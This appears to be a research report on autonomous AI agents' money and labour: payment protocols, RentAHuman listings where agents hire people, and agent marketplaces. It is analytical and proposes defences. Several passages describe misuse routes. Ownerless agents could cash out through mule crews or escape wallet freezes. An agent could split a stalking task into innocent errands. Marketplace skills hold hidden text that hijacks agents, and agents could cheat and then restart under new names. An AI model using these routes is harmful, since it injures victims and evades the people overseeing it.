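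The weak overall result in the bottom row combines two campaigns with different outcomes. Among software accounts, 38% of those with complaints led to no further successful purchase, compared with 18% of those without. For medicines the figures were 13% and 18%, so complaints did not seem to shut sellers out. The numbers are small (the 38% is six accounts out of 16), and some sellers may have stayed in business but learned to refuse the researchers' orders.

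Other evidence points to the same difference. A large software company had pursued every seller and complained again each time one found a new bank. One seller told its advertisers it was closing while it looked for new payment processing, and a forum member wrote that "the sun is setting" on the trade. A Latvian bank that processed payments for software sellers also collapsed at about that time, so the trade's decline can't be attributed to the complaints alone. The campaign against medicine sellers was less complete, and those sellers were richer and better organised.

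Surviving sellers adapted. Two software sellers dropped the complaining company's products, so it no longer had grounds to complain. Some pharmacies demanded identity documents to keep out test buyers, but real customers disliked this, and one advertiser said only about 10% of orders were now going through. Sellers who turned to PayPal or Bitcoin had little success because their customers were used to cards. McCoy and colleagues concluded that pressure on payments works best when it covers a whole trade and continues after the first closures. Park (2016) later found in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals* that payment pressure could also limit booters, the services that knock websites offline.

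Spammers depended on banks because their customers were ordinary people with Visa cards. If customers are willing to pay in cryptocurrency, as MaxiDed's were, a seller doesn't need a merchant account. Identity checks then matter mainly when someone converts the cryptocurrency into ordinary money.

### Four things an agent may need to do with money

An agent may need to hold money, make payments, receive them, and convert what it has into ordinary currency. Stablecoins have made the first three much easier. A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency token meant to keep the value of an ordinary currency. Agents mostly use USDC, which the company Circle issues and backs with dollars. A person or a program can create a wallet for it by generating a secret key.

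| Need | What an agent with no accountable owner can do | Where it gets stuck |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold money | Create its own wallet | Opening a bank account |
| Pay | Buy from any seller that accepts stablecoins | Sellers that want a card, or that turn agents away |
| Be paid | Receive stablecoins in its wallet | Customers who pay by card or bank transfer |
| Convert | Very little by itself | The identity check at an exchange or bank |

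These steps need not be a problem for an agent whose owner has passed the checks. The owner can fund the agent's wallet and withdraw its earnings through an account in the owner's own name.

### How a machine payment works

The most widely used system for these payments is x402, which Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, introduced in May 2025. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) explains that x402 makes the payment part of an ordinary request for a web page or piece of data. For example, an agent could use it to request a set of share prices that costs one cent.

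1. The agent asks the site for the prices.
2. The site answers with the code 402, meaning "Payment Required", and states how much to pay and where. The web's designers set the code aside in the 1990s, but it went almost unused.
3. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation for one cent, and the agent repeats its request with the authorisation attached.
4. A company called a facilitator checks the authorisation, records the transfer on a blockchain and pays the network's fee.
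5. The site sends the prices.

The agent can make the purchase without a person's approval or a card. The system suits tiny payments, since the fee on a one-cent card payment would be far more than a cent.

The protocol doesn't limit what an agent may spend or confirm that the seller delivered anything. Other companies add the spending limits. EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* (2026) describes an Amazon cloud service that lets a developer set a budget and an expiry time, and that checks each payment against the budget before signing it. With a $5 budget, an agent could make 500 one-cent purchases before the service refused. This protects an owner whose agent makes mistakes, but it doesn't constrain an agent that holds its own key, because that agent can sign any payment itself.

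Three newer standards also deal with agents' purchases. Google's AP2 is meant to verify that a user authorised a purchase, ACP lets people buy from shops inside a conversation with an assistant, and MPP handles payments between machines. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026) notes that they operate at different layers of the payment system, so one purchase could use several of them. According to Dune's *Market Data Feeds*, MPP lets an agent authorise a spending limit once and then make many small payments against it. Dune, a data company, sells queries this way to agents that have no account with it.

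### What companies launched in 2026

Mastercard launched Agent Pay for Machines in June. The company expects agents to buy services from each other continuously, sometimes for fractions of a cent, according to *AI agents are learning to spend money. Who will handle the payments?* (Adebayo, 2026). Mastercard has built its agent tools on x402, which can carry card payments as well as stablecoins. *AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a snack bar maker gives an agent $400 to run an advertising campaign, and the agent pays for the images, music and script as well as the advertising space.

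In August, Cloudflare, which runs much of the infrastructure that protects websites, announced wallets for the agents on its platform. PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Issues AI Agents a Wallet and Identity* (2026) explains that an agent can buy things within limits its creator sets. Cloudflare can also link the agent to the person or organisation that owns it, so a seller has somebody to hold responsible. This comes closer to giving an agent standing than a wallet alone does, but only if the owner is willing to be known.

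A week later Coinbase made it easier to sell to agents. PYMNTS's *Coinbase Enables Businesses to Get Paid by AI Agents* (2026) reports that businesses using Coinbase's checkout can now accept x402 payments and withdraw the money on demand. Coinbase's customer for this service is the business rather than the agent.

### How much agents really buy

Chainalysis counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase developed, by the third quarter of 2026. More than 87% were for less than ten cents. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports other signs of routine use. The median wait between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes, and about 90% of active wallets that qualified for the comparison received another deposit within 30 days.

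But the number of payments is easy to inflate. The facilitator covers the network fee, so a company can pay itself a million times for almost nothing. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traced who funded each wallet and where the money ended up. Hodge, at the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs, screened out suspicious payments and then looked for behaviour that suggested an agent. A third estimate, Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, removed payments that looked like tests or self-dealing.

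| Measurement | Coverage | Payments | Value before screening | Value after screening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ling and colleagues | Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | At most $20.3 million |
| Hodge | Three blockchains, from May 2025 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | $25.6 million |
| Visa | x402, May 2025 to April 2026 | 109.6 million, after screening | Not given | $15.0 million |

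Ling and colleagues found that 21% of the payments, accounting for 54% of the value, were fictitious. Nearly all of these came from three wallets that paid themselves about 27 million times and stopped within two seconds of each other in November 2025. Another 64% moved between wallets with linked funding. For example, one operator used 337 wallets to make more than 31 million payments to its own collection point, which sent 98% of the money back to the wallet that had funded the 337. Such payments could be a platform's internal bookkeeping for real customers rather than fakes, but they can't be counted as independent purchases.

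Only $187,861 of the payments to services in x402's main public catalogue can be shown to have come from payers with no detectable link to the service they paid. The total for independent purchases may be much higher, because private services don't appear in the catalogue. Most of the catalogue's listings are duplicates. Its 25,163 listings on Base lead to 811 recipients, of which only 249 had ever earned at least $10.

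Even a genuine purchase may not come from an agent, since ordinary scripts can use x402 too. Much of the trade in late 2025 was speculation that appeared to come from people creating joke cryptocurrencies. Hodge estimates that agents accounted for between 0.6% and 7.5% of the screened value, or $154,000 to $1.9 million since May 2025. He puts their recent spending at $5,000 to $11,000 a month, in line with the lower end. His test counts any wallet that always pays the same price as a script, so it probably misses agents that use a single service. Together, the agents he could identify spent less each month than it costs to rent one server with eight advanced chips.

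Growth may also have slowed. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (2026) counted 91.5 million payments on Base in a period that seems to end around the turn of the year. That would be two-thirds of the total Chainalysis reached by the third quarter. The methods differ, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little support to the prediction of exponential growth by Chainalysis's head of research. These figures leave out purchases agents make with their users' ordinary cards, which may be a larger business.

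### Money that sellers won't take

Some large companies turn agents away even when the agents can pay. Meta launched a personal agent called Muse on September 8, 2026, and Amazon blocked it about two weeks later. *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026) reports Amazon's complaint that Muse does not identify itself as an agent. Meta replies that the user approves every transaction, but Amazon cannot verify this. JPMorgan has barred all outside agents from its customers' accounts.

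These companies want to know who is responsible if something goes wrong. Visa points out that it is still unclear whether the user, the platform, the model's developer or the shop should pay when an agent buys the wrong thing. The identity company Proof has introduced x401, a protocol that lets a website ask for evidence linking an agent to a person whose government ID has been checked. If large sellers adopt it, an agent may have to identify the person behind it even when it pays in stablecoins. Because Amazon also competes for shoppers with companies like Meta, better identification may not persuade it to let Muse back in.

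### What an agent with no owner still has to buy

Agents with accountable owners don't need money mules, so lawful companies will probably get nearly all of their business. An agent without an accountable owner, or whose owner is hiding, can already hold and spend stablecoins, but it needs an intermediary to move money between stablecoins and the banking system.

An agent can need help with payments before it has any money. Customers of an ordinary online shop mostly pay by card, and a victim of invoice fraud sends a bank transfer. In both cases, somebody with a bank account has to receive the money and pass it on. The agent may need help again to pay a landlord, a tax office or a supplier that doesn't accept stablecoins.

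The second need should shrink as more sellers accept stablecoins, because an agent can then pay them without converting anything. When a seller later withdraws the money as dollars, the exchange checks the seller and may know nothing about the agent. Easier lawful payment could therefore make identity checks at exchanges a weaker safeguard, even if everyone follows the rules. Demand for people who can bring ordinary money in should last longer.

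Whether anyone supplies this service depends on how much the agent earns. An intermediary that kept 20% would get about $25 from the $126 that won AI Digest's T-shirt contest, and hardly anyone would take responsibility for tax, refunds and complaints for that amount. The same share of a single $50,000 invoice fraud would be $10,000. The first intermediaries for ownerless agents are therefore likely to be cash-out crews that already serve human criminals, and they may not know or care that a customer is software.

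A separate cash-out trade for agents seems unlikely in the next year or two, because the measured spending is far too small to support one. Agents would also be easy to cheat, since they can't sue and have no contacts in the trade to warn, so they would have even more reason than human criminals to use a guarantee market.

Stablecoins also have a choke point. Hodge found that 99.6% of x402's value moved in USDC, a higher concentration than among the spam trade's banks, and Circle, which issues USDC, can freeze it in a particular wallet. Facilitators are easier to replace. Ling and colleagues identified 30 in all, though the largest handled 64% of the payments they counted on Base.

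Anyone trying to cut off an agent's payments would first have to find its wallet. The public registries of agents are voluntary, and monitoring systems that look for large transfers will miss payments of a few cents. Test purchases might work as they did against spam, because buying something from a suspect agent reveals the wallet that receives the money. But a software pirate who lost a merchant account could spend weeks finding another bank, while an agent can create a new wallet immediately and for free. An agent that spends its income quickly would also lose little when its old wallet is frozen. Mule accounts take longer to replace, so an agent that depends on bank transfers or card payments is easier to stop than one that earns and spends only stablecoins.

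## RentAHuman: agents that hire people

An agent with money can try to pay people for tasks it can't do itself, such as carrying a parcel or signing a lease. GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit in 2023, but the site was built for human customers, and a researcher had to operate the browser. RentAHuman, which Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched on February 1, 2026, lets software hire people directly.

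### From request to payment

According to *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026), an agent can connect to the site through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI models to outside tools, or through an API, an interface through which any program can send requests. The agent can then search people's profiles by location, skill and hourly rate. It can message one person directly, or post a task and choose among the applicants.

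Suppose an agent needs someone to collect a parcel. It posts the address, a price of $40 and the proof it requires, such as a photo that records when and where the worker took it. People apply, the agent picks one, and the site holds the $40 in escrow while the worker fetches the parcel. The worker uploads the photo, the agent approves it, and the site releases the money after taking a cut.

Escrow shows that the customer has the money, but the customer still decides whether the work is good enough. Having many applicants doesn't guarantee that a task gets done either. In *Rent-a-Human*, Landes reports that a real $40 job to collect a parcel drew 30 applicants in launch week and was still not done.

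The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* reports that the site paid workers in stablecoins at launch. By July the site was using ordinary cards and bank transfers, according to *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a JURIST commentary by an Iranian lawyer. The lawyer tried to register as a worker and learned that paid tasks were not available in Iran, so banks still limit who can work for AI agents.

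### The first count of what customers wanted

The main evidence about the site comes from its first three weeks. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 task listings that were public on February 20. A single listing can have places for hundreds of workers, and the 303 listings had 12,049 places in total.

Two researchers separately marked each listing as relevant to security or not, discussed their disagreements, and sorted the relevant listings into six classes of abuse.

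| Class of abuse | Listings | Median price per worker | Most places in one listing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opening accounts for other people | 8 | $13 | 100 |
| Standing in for somebody else, as in job interviews | 4 | $60 an hour | 1 |
| Checking facts about places, organisations or people | 12 | $10 | 10 |
| Following and commenting on social media | 5 | $1 | 500 |
| Help with one-time login codes | 1 | $60 | 1 |
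| Registering with financial sites to earn referral bonuses | 5 | $4 | 50 |

Mehta and Deshkumar write that all six kinds of abuse were on sale for a median of $25 per worker. But $25 is the median for all listings on the site, including lawful ones and excluding two joke offers of about a million dollars. Four of the six kinds had medians of $13 or less, while the other two cost much more.

Many of the 12 listings in the largest class also look harmless. Seven asked people to phone a public library and confirm its opening hours, and another asked for a photo of a glacier with the location recorded. The researchers also marked a request to meet somebody at a door in Barcelona with a cold soft drink as security-relevant. They included such listings because the same method could gather facts for an attack. That is a fair warning, but it is not evidence that anyone was planning an attack. A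 listing that asked workers to find a named person in San Francisco and approach them is more worrying.

Nearly 92% of the listings allowed remote work, even though the site offers to "give your AI a body". The study reports that 14 listings, or 8.3%, required someone at a particular place, but 14 out of 303 is less than 5%.

### How many customers were agents?

The site's server gives each account an identifier that depends on how the account connects. Mehta and Deshkumar used these identifiers to work out that 52 of the 303 listings came through the API and 47 through MCP. They call these 99 listings (32.7%) "programmatic". The other 204 came through the website.

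The researchers acknowledge that a programmatic listing may not come from an autonomous agent. A person can write a short script to post 20 similar jobs, and an agent connected through MCP may have a person approving each step. The researchers therefore looked for signs of automation. The busiest MCP account had posted 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds. Many listings had nearly identical titles, and some required workers to send their results to an address where software would read them. These signs make automation likely, but a script without AI would produce them too.

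The researchers call 32.7% a lower bound, because a bot that uses the website looks like a person. That is right for automated posting, but the true share for autonomous agents could be lower or higher. Five accounts posted 49 of the 99 listings, so a few enthusiasts could have produced many of them. Programmatic listings were also most common in launch week and fell to 24.3% of all listings afterwards.

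A few listings look like the work of agents. An account called "Cursor Agent" posted seven programming and design jobs, apparently from inside a code editor, so a coding assistant may have been passing on parts of its task. Another account offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, with measurements and screw positions, and explained, "I need a body," though a person could have written that as a joke.

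Workers couldn't tell whether an agent had posted a listing either, because the site's own data described the poster as human in 300 of the 303 listings, including all those that came through MCP or the API. heise online's *Rent a human* found that people as well as agents were writing requests, some apparently nonsense meant to feed the hype. Within a week, people looking for work had also filled the board with advertisements for themselves, as Futurism's *Jobless Men Keep Going* describes.

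### Seven screening rules

Mehta and Deshkumar also tested whether simple screening could have caught the abuse. They wrote seven rules. Five flag wording about account creation, shared passwords, login codes, impersonation and paid follows. Another flags attempts to move contact or payment off the site, and the last flags listings that offer many places at a low price. The rules flagged 52 listings, and the researchers judged 51 of the flags correct.

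That doesn't match the study's table, where the six classes contain only 35 listings. Two listings received two labels each, so there may be only 33 different listings. The method should assign every abusive listing a class, but the study doesn't explain the other 16 or more. If only the 35 were abusive, about a third of the flags were wrong.

The test would favor the rules even if the counts agreed. The researchers wrote the rules after labelling the same 303 listings, so they could fit them to cases they already knew. New listings would be a fairer test. When the rules flagged two borderline listings, the researchers reviewed them and decided both were abusive, so two possible errors became successes. They also did not count obvious tests and spam as false positives. None of the rules targets phone calls or photographs, which make up much of the largest class.

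The reported agreement between the two researchers has a problem too. They give a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 for the first round of labelling. Kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The two labelers disagreed about 24 of the 303 listings, so they agreed on 92.1%. If each marked about 51 listings as abusive, they would agree 72% of the time by chance, and kappa would be about 0.72. With two possible labels and 24 disagreements, kappa can't exceed about 0.84, however many listings each of them marked. A kappa of 0.72 is respectable, so the labels are probably usable, but somebody should recheck the study's arithmetic before relying on its exact percentages.

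Its broader finding is better supported. A listing that asked for as many as 100 new accounts with shared passwords stayed up until it ended, so the site evidently wasn't screening for even crude cases. Basic rules would have caught those, but would catch fewer once posters learned to word their requests more carefully.

### Many applicants and little paid work

A listing shows that somebody wanted a job done, but not that anyone did it. The study states that 295 of the 303 listings (97.4%) were at least partly filled, but its status table has only 85 listings that were assigned, completed or partly filled. The 295 seems to be a count of places, since nine listings reportedly accounted for 194 of them. If so, 2.4% of the 12,049 places were filled, while another table gives 0.8%.

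The number of applications also varies, from 29,953 in one place to 50,953 in another. Even the lower number is about 100 applications for each of the 295 filled spots.

Some customers may have got work without paying for it. One researcher applied for a job to follow an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot as proof. The customer never accepted the application or paid. The researchers suspect this is widespread because 35 of the 37 "completed" listings had no filled places, but customers may also have closed listings they no longer needed.

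WIRED reporter Reece Rogers spent two days on the site and had no more luck. Ars Technica also published his account. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* reports that he lowered his rate to $5 an hour and heard from no agents. He applied to put up flyers for 50 cents each and took a taxi to collect them, but they weren't ready. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers to Anthropic and sent ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated. Every job he tried turned out to be advertising for an AI startup.

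In March, a bot called Klawfman posted a widely shared job offering $270 to someone who would free a lobster and film it. The worker released the lobster into the sea and complained that he hadn't been paid, but the people running the bot replied that they had sent the money. Futurism's *Liberation Day* adds that the episode was not strictly automated.

According to Becher, Tani said workers had completed more than 5,500 jobs by March, when the site had about 590,000 registered workers. Unless the real number of jobs was much higher, fewer than one in 100 registered workers can have completed one.

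The German newspaper *Die Zeit* found even less, according to a summary of its investigation in *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026) by Artificial Studio, a company that sells AI image tools. In February, a researcher discovered that anyone could read the site's internal data without a password. Every profile showed zero bookings, and more than 400,000 of the 500,000 profiles were duplicates. The lack of bookings is hard to reconcile with the filled places in Mehta and Deshkumar's data, unless the site's figure counted only direct bookings. If the number of duplicates is right, the site had less than a fifth of the workers it advertised.

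### What the site became

The number of profiles has since levelled off. JURIST reported more than 776,000 in July, and RentAHuman's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, showed about 787,000 in December. Even if none are duplicates, that is roughly one profile for every 10,000 people in the world. At that rate, a town of 50,000 would have about five, and not all of them would be available at any given time.

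The home page now advertises to people as well as to agents. It offers sign campaigns on busy corners, design comparisons, user testing and data collection. Y Combinator's *RentAHuman*, a profile of the three-person company, mentions jobs such as recording household chores to train robots and helping with a laundromat that an AI manages. Human customers with names and budgets are probably easier to build a business on than anonymous agents.

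In the same profile, Liteplo reports $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue within two weeks of launch. The site sells verified profiles to workers for $9.99 a month, so if most of the money came from those, about 2,000 people were paying for a better chance of work. The site may have earned more at that stage from people looking for jobs than from agents offering them.

Nobody seems to have published an independent count of completed jobs since February. On its home page, RentAHuman tells customers to check that a worker's profile is verified but doesn't mention checking the customer. No court seems to have ruled on a case about the site.

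Rivals offer different services. Humwork, another Y Combinator-backed company, connects a stuck agent to a human expert, such as an engineer or lawyer, in about 30 seconds. Because it sells expertise, better models could reduce demand for it. Claw Earn holds payments for tasks in blockchain contracts. According to AI Agent Store's *Terms of Service*, its operator does not mediate between buyers and workers, so an unpaid worker has even less help.

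Demand from agents may be weak in general. WinFuture's *Airbnb, Uber und Co* (2026) reported in November that hardly anyone was using agents for real transactions, based on figures from Uber, DoorDash and Airbnb. These companies already sell rides, meals and rooms to millions of people, so a shortage of supply can't explain the low use. Users may not yet trust an agent to place the order.

### The same jobs on an ordinary freelance site

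People were buying this kind of help long before agents could. In *Dirty Jobs*, Motoyama, McCoy and colleagues analysed about seven years of data from Freelancer.com, a general freelance marketplace, and posted jobs of their own. Krebs on Security, a security news site, reports that 65% to 70% of the more than 84,000 jobs looked legitimate. The rest were mostly for registering accounts, supplying friends and followers, manipulating search results, and posting advertisements or sending bulk e-mail.

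Abuse therefore made up about 30% of the jobs on Freelancer.com, compared with 12% to 17% on RentAHuman, depending on which of Mehta and Deshkumar's totals is right. The two teams defined abuse differently, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. But they are not evidence that a site for agents attracts more abuse than an ordinary one.

RentAHuman was also expensive for standard goods. In 2011, phone-verified Gmail accounts cost 30 cents each and Facebook friends 2.6 cents each when bought by the thousand. In 2026, customers on RentAHuman offered $12 to $15 for a Gmail account with a phone service attached, and typically $1 for a follow. Prices have changed since 2011, and some of the accounts had to be American, but these differences are unlikely to explain a gap of about 40 times. A professional spammer would go to an account merchant, so the customers on RentAHuman were probably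 newcomers or people trying out their software.

### One task in harmless pieces

A worker who sees a single errand often can't judge what it is for. JURIST gives the example of a user who wants to know everything about another person's daily routine. An agent could split the job into small observations and give each one to a different worker. Only the agent and its user would see all the results.

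Splitting up a job can also make it easier to buy. Few strangers would agree to follow somebody, but many would take a photo of a street. In transaction cost economics terms, the split replaces one highly specific job with several nearly standard ones.

The disadvantage is that more things can go wrong. If a plan needs three errands on the same day and each has an 80% chance of success, the plan works only about half the time. On a site where most places go unfilled, the chance would be much lower. Plans that can wait for a replacement worker are less vulnerable.

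Human criminals already hire people who don't know what the work is for. Some find web developers and translators on ordinary forums, for example. An agent can write and assign such tasks much faster than a person can. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that agents could commit physical crimes through the people they hire. It analyses the chain from user to agent to worker using agency law, the law on acting on someone else's behalf.

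Liability depends largely on what each person knew. Most serious crimes require intent, knowledge or recklessness, so a worker with no reason for suspicion is usually innocent. A user who wanted the crime committed is usually guilty, because many legal systems treat someone who acts through an unwitting helper as the offender. Hiring the worker through an AI agent may make the user's role harder to prove, but it doesn't obviously change the principle.

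Responsibility is harder to assign when the user gave the agent a lawful goal and never saw the unlawful errand it came up with. JURIST points out that such a user didn't intend the harm and may not have been able to foresee it, so the victim may have nobody to hold responsible. This defence should weaken as agents' misconduct becomes better known, at least in civil cases, which depend on what a careful person would have foreseen. If the agent has no owner, there is no user to sue.

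An agent can't be a party to a contract. If it doesn't pay a worker, that person might have a claim against the agent's developer, the account owner or the site, but the law hasn't settled which. Detailed instructions could make the worker an employee, and software can specify a job more exactly than most managers do. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court gave Uber drivers the right to a minimum wage, largely because Uber controlled their work closely.

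The site's operator may try to avoid responsibility through its terms. Taskrabbit's *Global Terms of Service* already disclaims any control over whether tasks are legal. Such terms can limit claims by customers and workers who accept them, but a victim who has never used the site hasn't agreed to them.

The operator is also in the best position to notice a divided task, because it can see every job a customer has posted. Checking listings one at a time will miss the connection. Comparing a customer's jobs with each other would work better, especially if the operator knows who the customer is and can recognise them under another account. Mehta and Deshkumar's proposals include limits on how quickly an account can post, human approval for riskier listings, and a label that tells workers whether software posted the job. The label would give workers a reason to ask about the job's purpose, though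 it would not reveal it.

### What an agent can pay a person to do

Mehta and Deshkumar conclude that the question about agents should now be "What can AI agents pay a human to do?" This is a sound principle for judging risk. If hiring someone to visit a building costs $20, we learn little about what a model's user can achieve from a test showing that the model can't visit the building itself.

But their evidence doesn't show how much agents can buy, because it consists mainly of requests and offered prices, and customers filled less than 3% of the places they offered. An agent that needs something carried, printed or repaired will usually do better with a courier, printer or repair firm, which has staff nearby and a reputation to protect. RentAHuman mainly adds odd jobs that no company sells, such as standing on a corner with a sign.

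A hired person can also supply legal standing by opening an account or passing an identity check under their own name. This differs from other hired work because the person's obligations continue after the job ends. Suppose lending a name for an account carries a 2% chance of a $10,000 loss from debts, fines or a closed bank account. The expected cost is $200, so a worker who understood the risk would not accept $13. Someone who sells their name for a low price probably doesn't understand the risk, is desperate, or plans to cheat the buyer.

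The worker could easily cheat, because the bank or platform treats the worker as the account's owner, who can reset the password, keep the balance or close the account. A customer who needs to use someone's name for longer than a day therefore needs a continuing relationship with someone trustworthy. Andon Labs fills this role for its agent Luna by holding the lease and employing the staff.

Agents will probably be able to hire people easily for errands well before they can get reliable standing by paying strangers for it. Escrow records could show whether this is starting to happen, including how many customers paid, how many of those were software, and whether the same customers came back.

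## Agents that hire other AI systems

Agents can pay other AI systems to do some tasks they can't do themselves, as long as the work requires neither a body nor a legal name. For example, an agent can hire another system to translate a contract or check a program for security flaws, often within minutes. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, so a model may refuse a task it has the skill to do. A determined user will then look for a model that complies.

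### The marketplaces of 2026

On June 30, 2026, the cryptocurrency exchange OKX opened a test version of OKX AI, which it compared to the freelance site Upwork. According to The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026), developers can list an agent with its services and prices, or an agent can post a task and look for another agent to do it.

Suppose a shop's agent needs product descriptions translated into Portuguese. It can pick a listed translation agent and pay immediately for each request if it needs only a few sentences, or hold the payment in escrow until delivery if it needs a whole catalogue. Both payments use stablecoins, and the translator's ratings from both kinds of job accumulate under one identity.

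OKX first tried its marketplace for AI agents with 50 providers, according to The Paypers' *OKX launches marketplace for AI agents to transact*. A hackathon entry on HackQuest describes an agent that joined later, listed as number 4187, which sells other agents help with finding tasks, monitoring escrow payments and auditing reputations.

Smaller sites had appeared early in the year, when OpenClaw suddenly became popular. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) describes several. ClawGig and Dotblack advertised jobs and services, while ClawTasks, Clawlancer and WORQ focused more on bounties, escrow or delegation between agents. New agents could join cheaply, the sites verified little, and most agents had too short a history for customers to judge them.

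The business around OpenClaw was still small. *ASTELD* (2026) puts the combined revenue of more than 180 startups at just over $320,000 a month in April, or about $1,800 each. The total includes hosting and software integration, so only part of it can come from agents hiring other agents.

An agent can also acquire a skill, sometimes for free, instead of paying a specialist. On OpenClaw's marketplace ClawHub, a skill is a package that teaches an agent a task. *Governance by Design* (2026) counted about 3,500 active skills in March, after a clean-up, and *ASTELD* later gives more than 40,000. *ASTELD* also cites an assessment that judged only 47% of them safe. Another 36% contained text that could hijack the agent reading it, and 8% tried to send data out.

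### A simulated labour market

Little public data exists on completed jobs, so Chiu and colleagues built a simulated freelance site. In each round, an agent either bids for jobs or trains to get better at one type of task. Customers can see an agent's bid and its reputation for the type of task, but not its real skill. Reputation depends mostly on recent results.

The site ranks bidders by a score. In the standard version, leaving out random variation, the score is proportional to:

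reputation^0.6 ÷ (bid ÷ budget)^0.4

This formula shows how hard it is to enter the market. If an established agent has a reputation of 0.8 out of 1 and bids the full budget of $100, a newcomer with a reputation of 0.5 has to bid about $49 to get the same score. A newcomer with low costs can afford that for a while, but one that spends $60 per job on computing loses money until its reputation improves.

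Established agents also benefit because software can do many jobs at once. When a popular human translator runs out of free hours, customers have to try somebody else, but a popular agent can run more copies. The researchers tested this with 100 agents that acted at random. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same share and close to 1 when one participant has nearly everything. It was 0.70 when all jobs were of one type and 0.24 when there were 64 types. Since these agents had no strategy, the concentration came from the market's rules. More job types left room for specialists because agents had a separate reputation for each type.

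Eight language models then competed with two simple programs. The open model GPT-OSS-120B won the most work, 15%, by bidding only 55% of the budget on average. GPT-5 came a close second with one of the lowest average reputations, while one of the simple programs won only 5% despite having one of the highest. Average reputation therefore predicted success poorly, perhaps partly because customers looked only at a bidder's reputation for the task they needed.

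The rules also affected what customers got. When the site published winning prices, late bids fell from 71% to 61% of the budget. Paying for quality instead of a flat fee roughly doubled the benefit to customers. In another test, agents prompted to think about their rivals moved towards a task that had suddenly become more valuable, but returned to their old specialty when established agents kept winning.

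These results are for 2025 models under one set of rules. The simulation also left out disputes, collusion and fake feedback, and each agent kept the same identity throughout. On a real site, an agent with a bad record might open a new account.

### Why a good record may mean little

Identities were easy to create on Moltbook, a social network for agents. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) reports that the site claimed 1.5 million agents within 72 hours. Wiz, a security company, traced them to about 17,000 human owners, and one researcher showed that a single agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts. On a marketplace, an owner could use such accounts to praise one agent, or to replace an agent that has cheated somebody.

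Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model the second danger. Leaving aside the cost of doing honest work well, the immediate gain from cheating is:

(share it can steal − fee − stake it forfeits) × money handled − cost of restarting

The stake is a deposit that the marketplace keeps if the agent cheats, measured here as a share of the money handled. Suppose an agent handles $1,000 a week, earns a 5% fee, could steal 80%, and can restart under a new name for $20. With no stake, cheating once gains it $730, which is the $800 it steals minus the $50 fee it gives up and the $20 restart. If the new identity earns nothing for ten weeks and then earns as much as the old one, the agent loses $500 in fees, so cheating pays. If recovery takes 20 weeks, it loses $1,000 and would do better to stay honest.

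A better reputation doesn't always solve this, because it brings in more customers and so more money to steal. A stake can help. In the ten-week case, a 30% stake cuts the immediate gain to $430, less than the $500 in lost fees. But honest agents have to tie up the same money, and newcomers may not have it. Gatta and colleagues offer a theory rather than measurements, so the numbers show only the direction of each effect.

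Technical standards don't remove the problem. ERC-8004, a standard for blockchain registries of agents' identities and reputations, runs on 16 networks, according to Ethereum's page *AI agents*. It can show that the same account did two jobs, but not who owns the account. OKX's single identity for each agent has the same weakness unless OKX knows each agent's owner and can recognise them when they return.

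Escrow reduces what a seller can steal, but somebody still has to judge the work. *Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) tested this with 25 agents that traded real coding, data and document tasks in a simulated market. The buyer had to pay half the agreed price, then inspected the work and decided how much of the rest to pay. Buyers underpaid for 14% of the adequate work. They could recognise excellent work and complete failures, but what they paid for poor work in between had little to do with its quality.

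The agents adapted by trading repeatedly with partners they knew, as criminals do when they can't trust strangers. When Liu and colleagues revealed which family of models each agent used, agents mostly stopped trading with those from other families, and the work got no better.

### What criminals buy

Criminals have been able to buy AI services since 2023, but evidence about the trade is limited. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that incident reports rarely name the model involved. The best evidence comes from criminals' forums. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, collected about 175,000 threads containing AI-related keywords, from November 2022 to July 2026. They analysed several thousand closely, and one of them read more than 20,000 other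 discussions.

Sellers advertised "dark AI", chatbots that supposedly had special training in crime and no safety limits. The researchers found many requests for free access but no significant evidence that the products helped anyone. The apparent developers of one withdrew it and admitted it was just an unrestricted chatbot, built on an open model that anybody could use. Interest declined from early 2024.

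Many of these products seem to have been the same few models under different names. Hughes and colleagues cite research that Lin and colleagues did in 2023, which found that 212 such services relied on eight underlying models. There seems to be no comparable count for 2026.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) looked for models without safety limits and found 188 web applications, but only 32 listings on three underground forums. Most of the applications offered uncensored chat, which isn't necessarily criminal. Experienced forum members taught newcomers to build substitutes for the commercial products. Sellers of such models therefore have little to offer that buyers can't make cheaply themselves, which probably explains why the trade stayed small.

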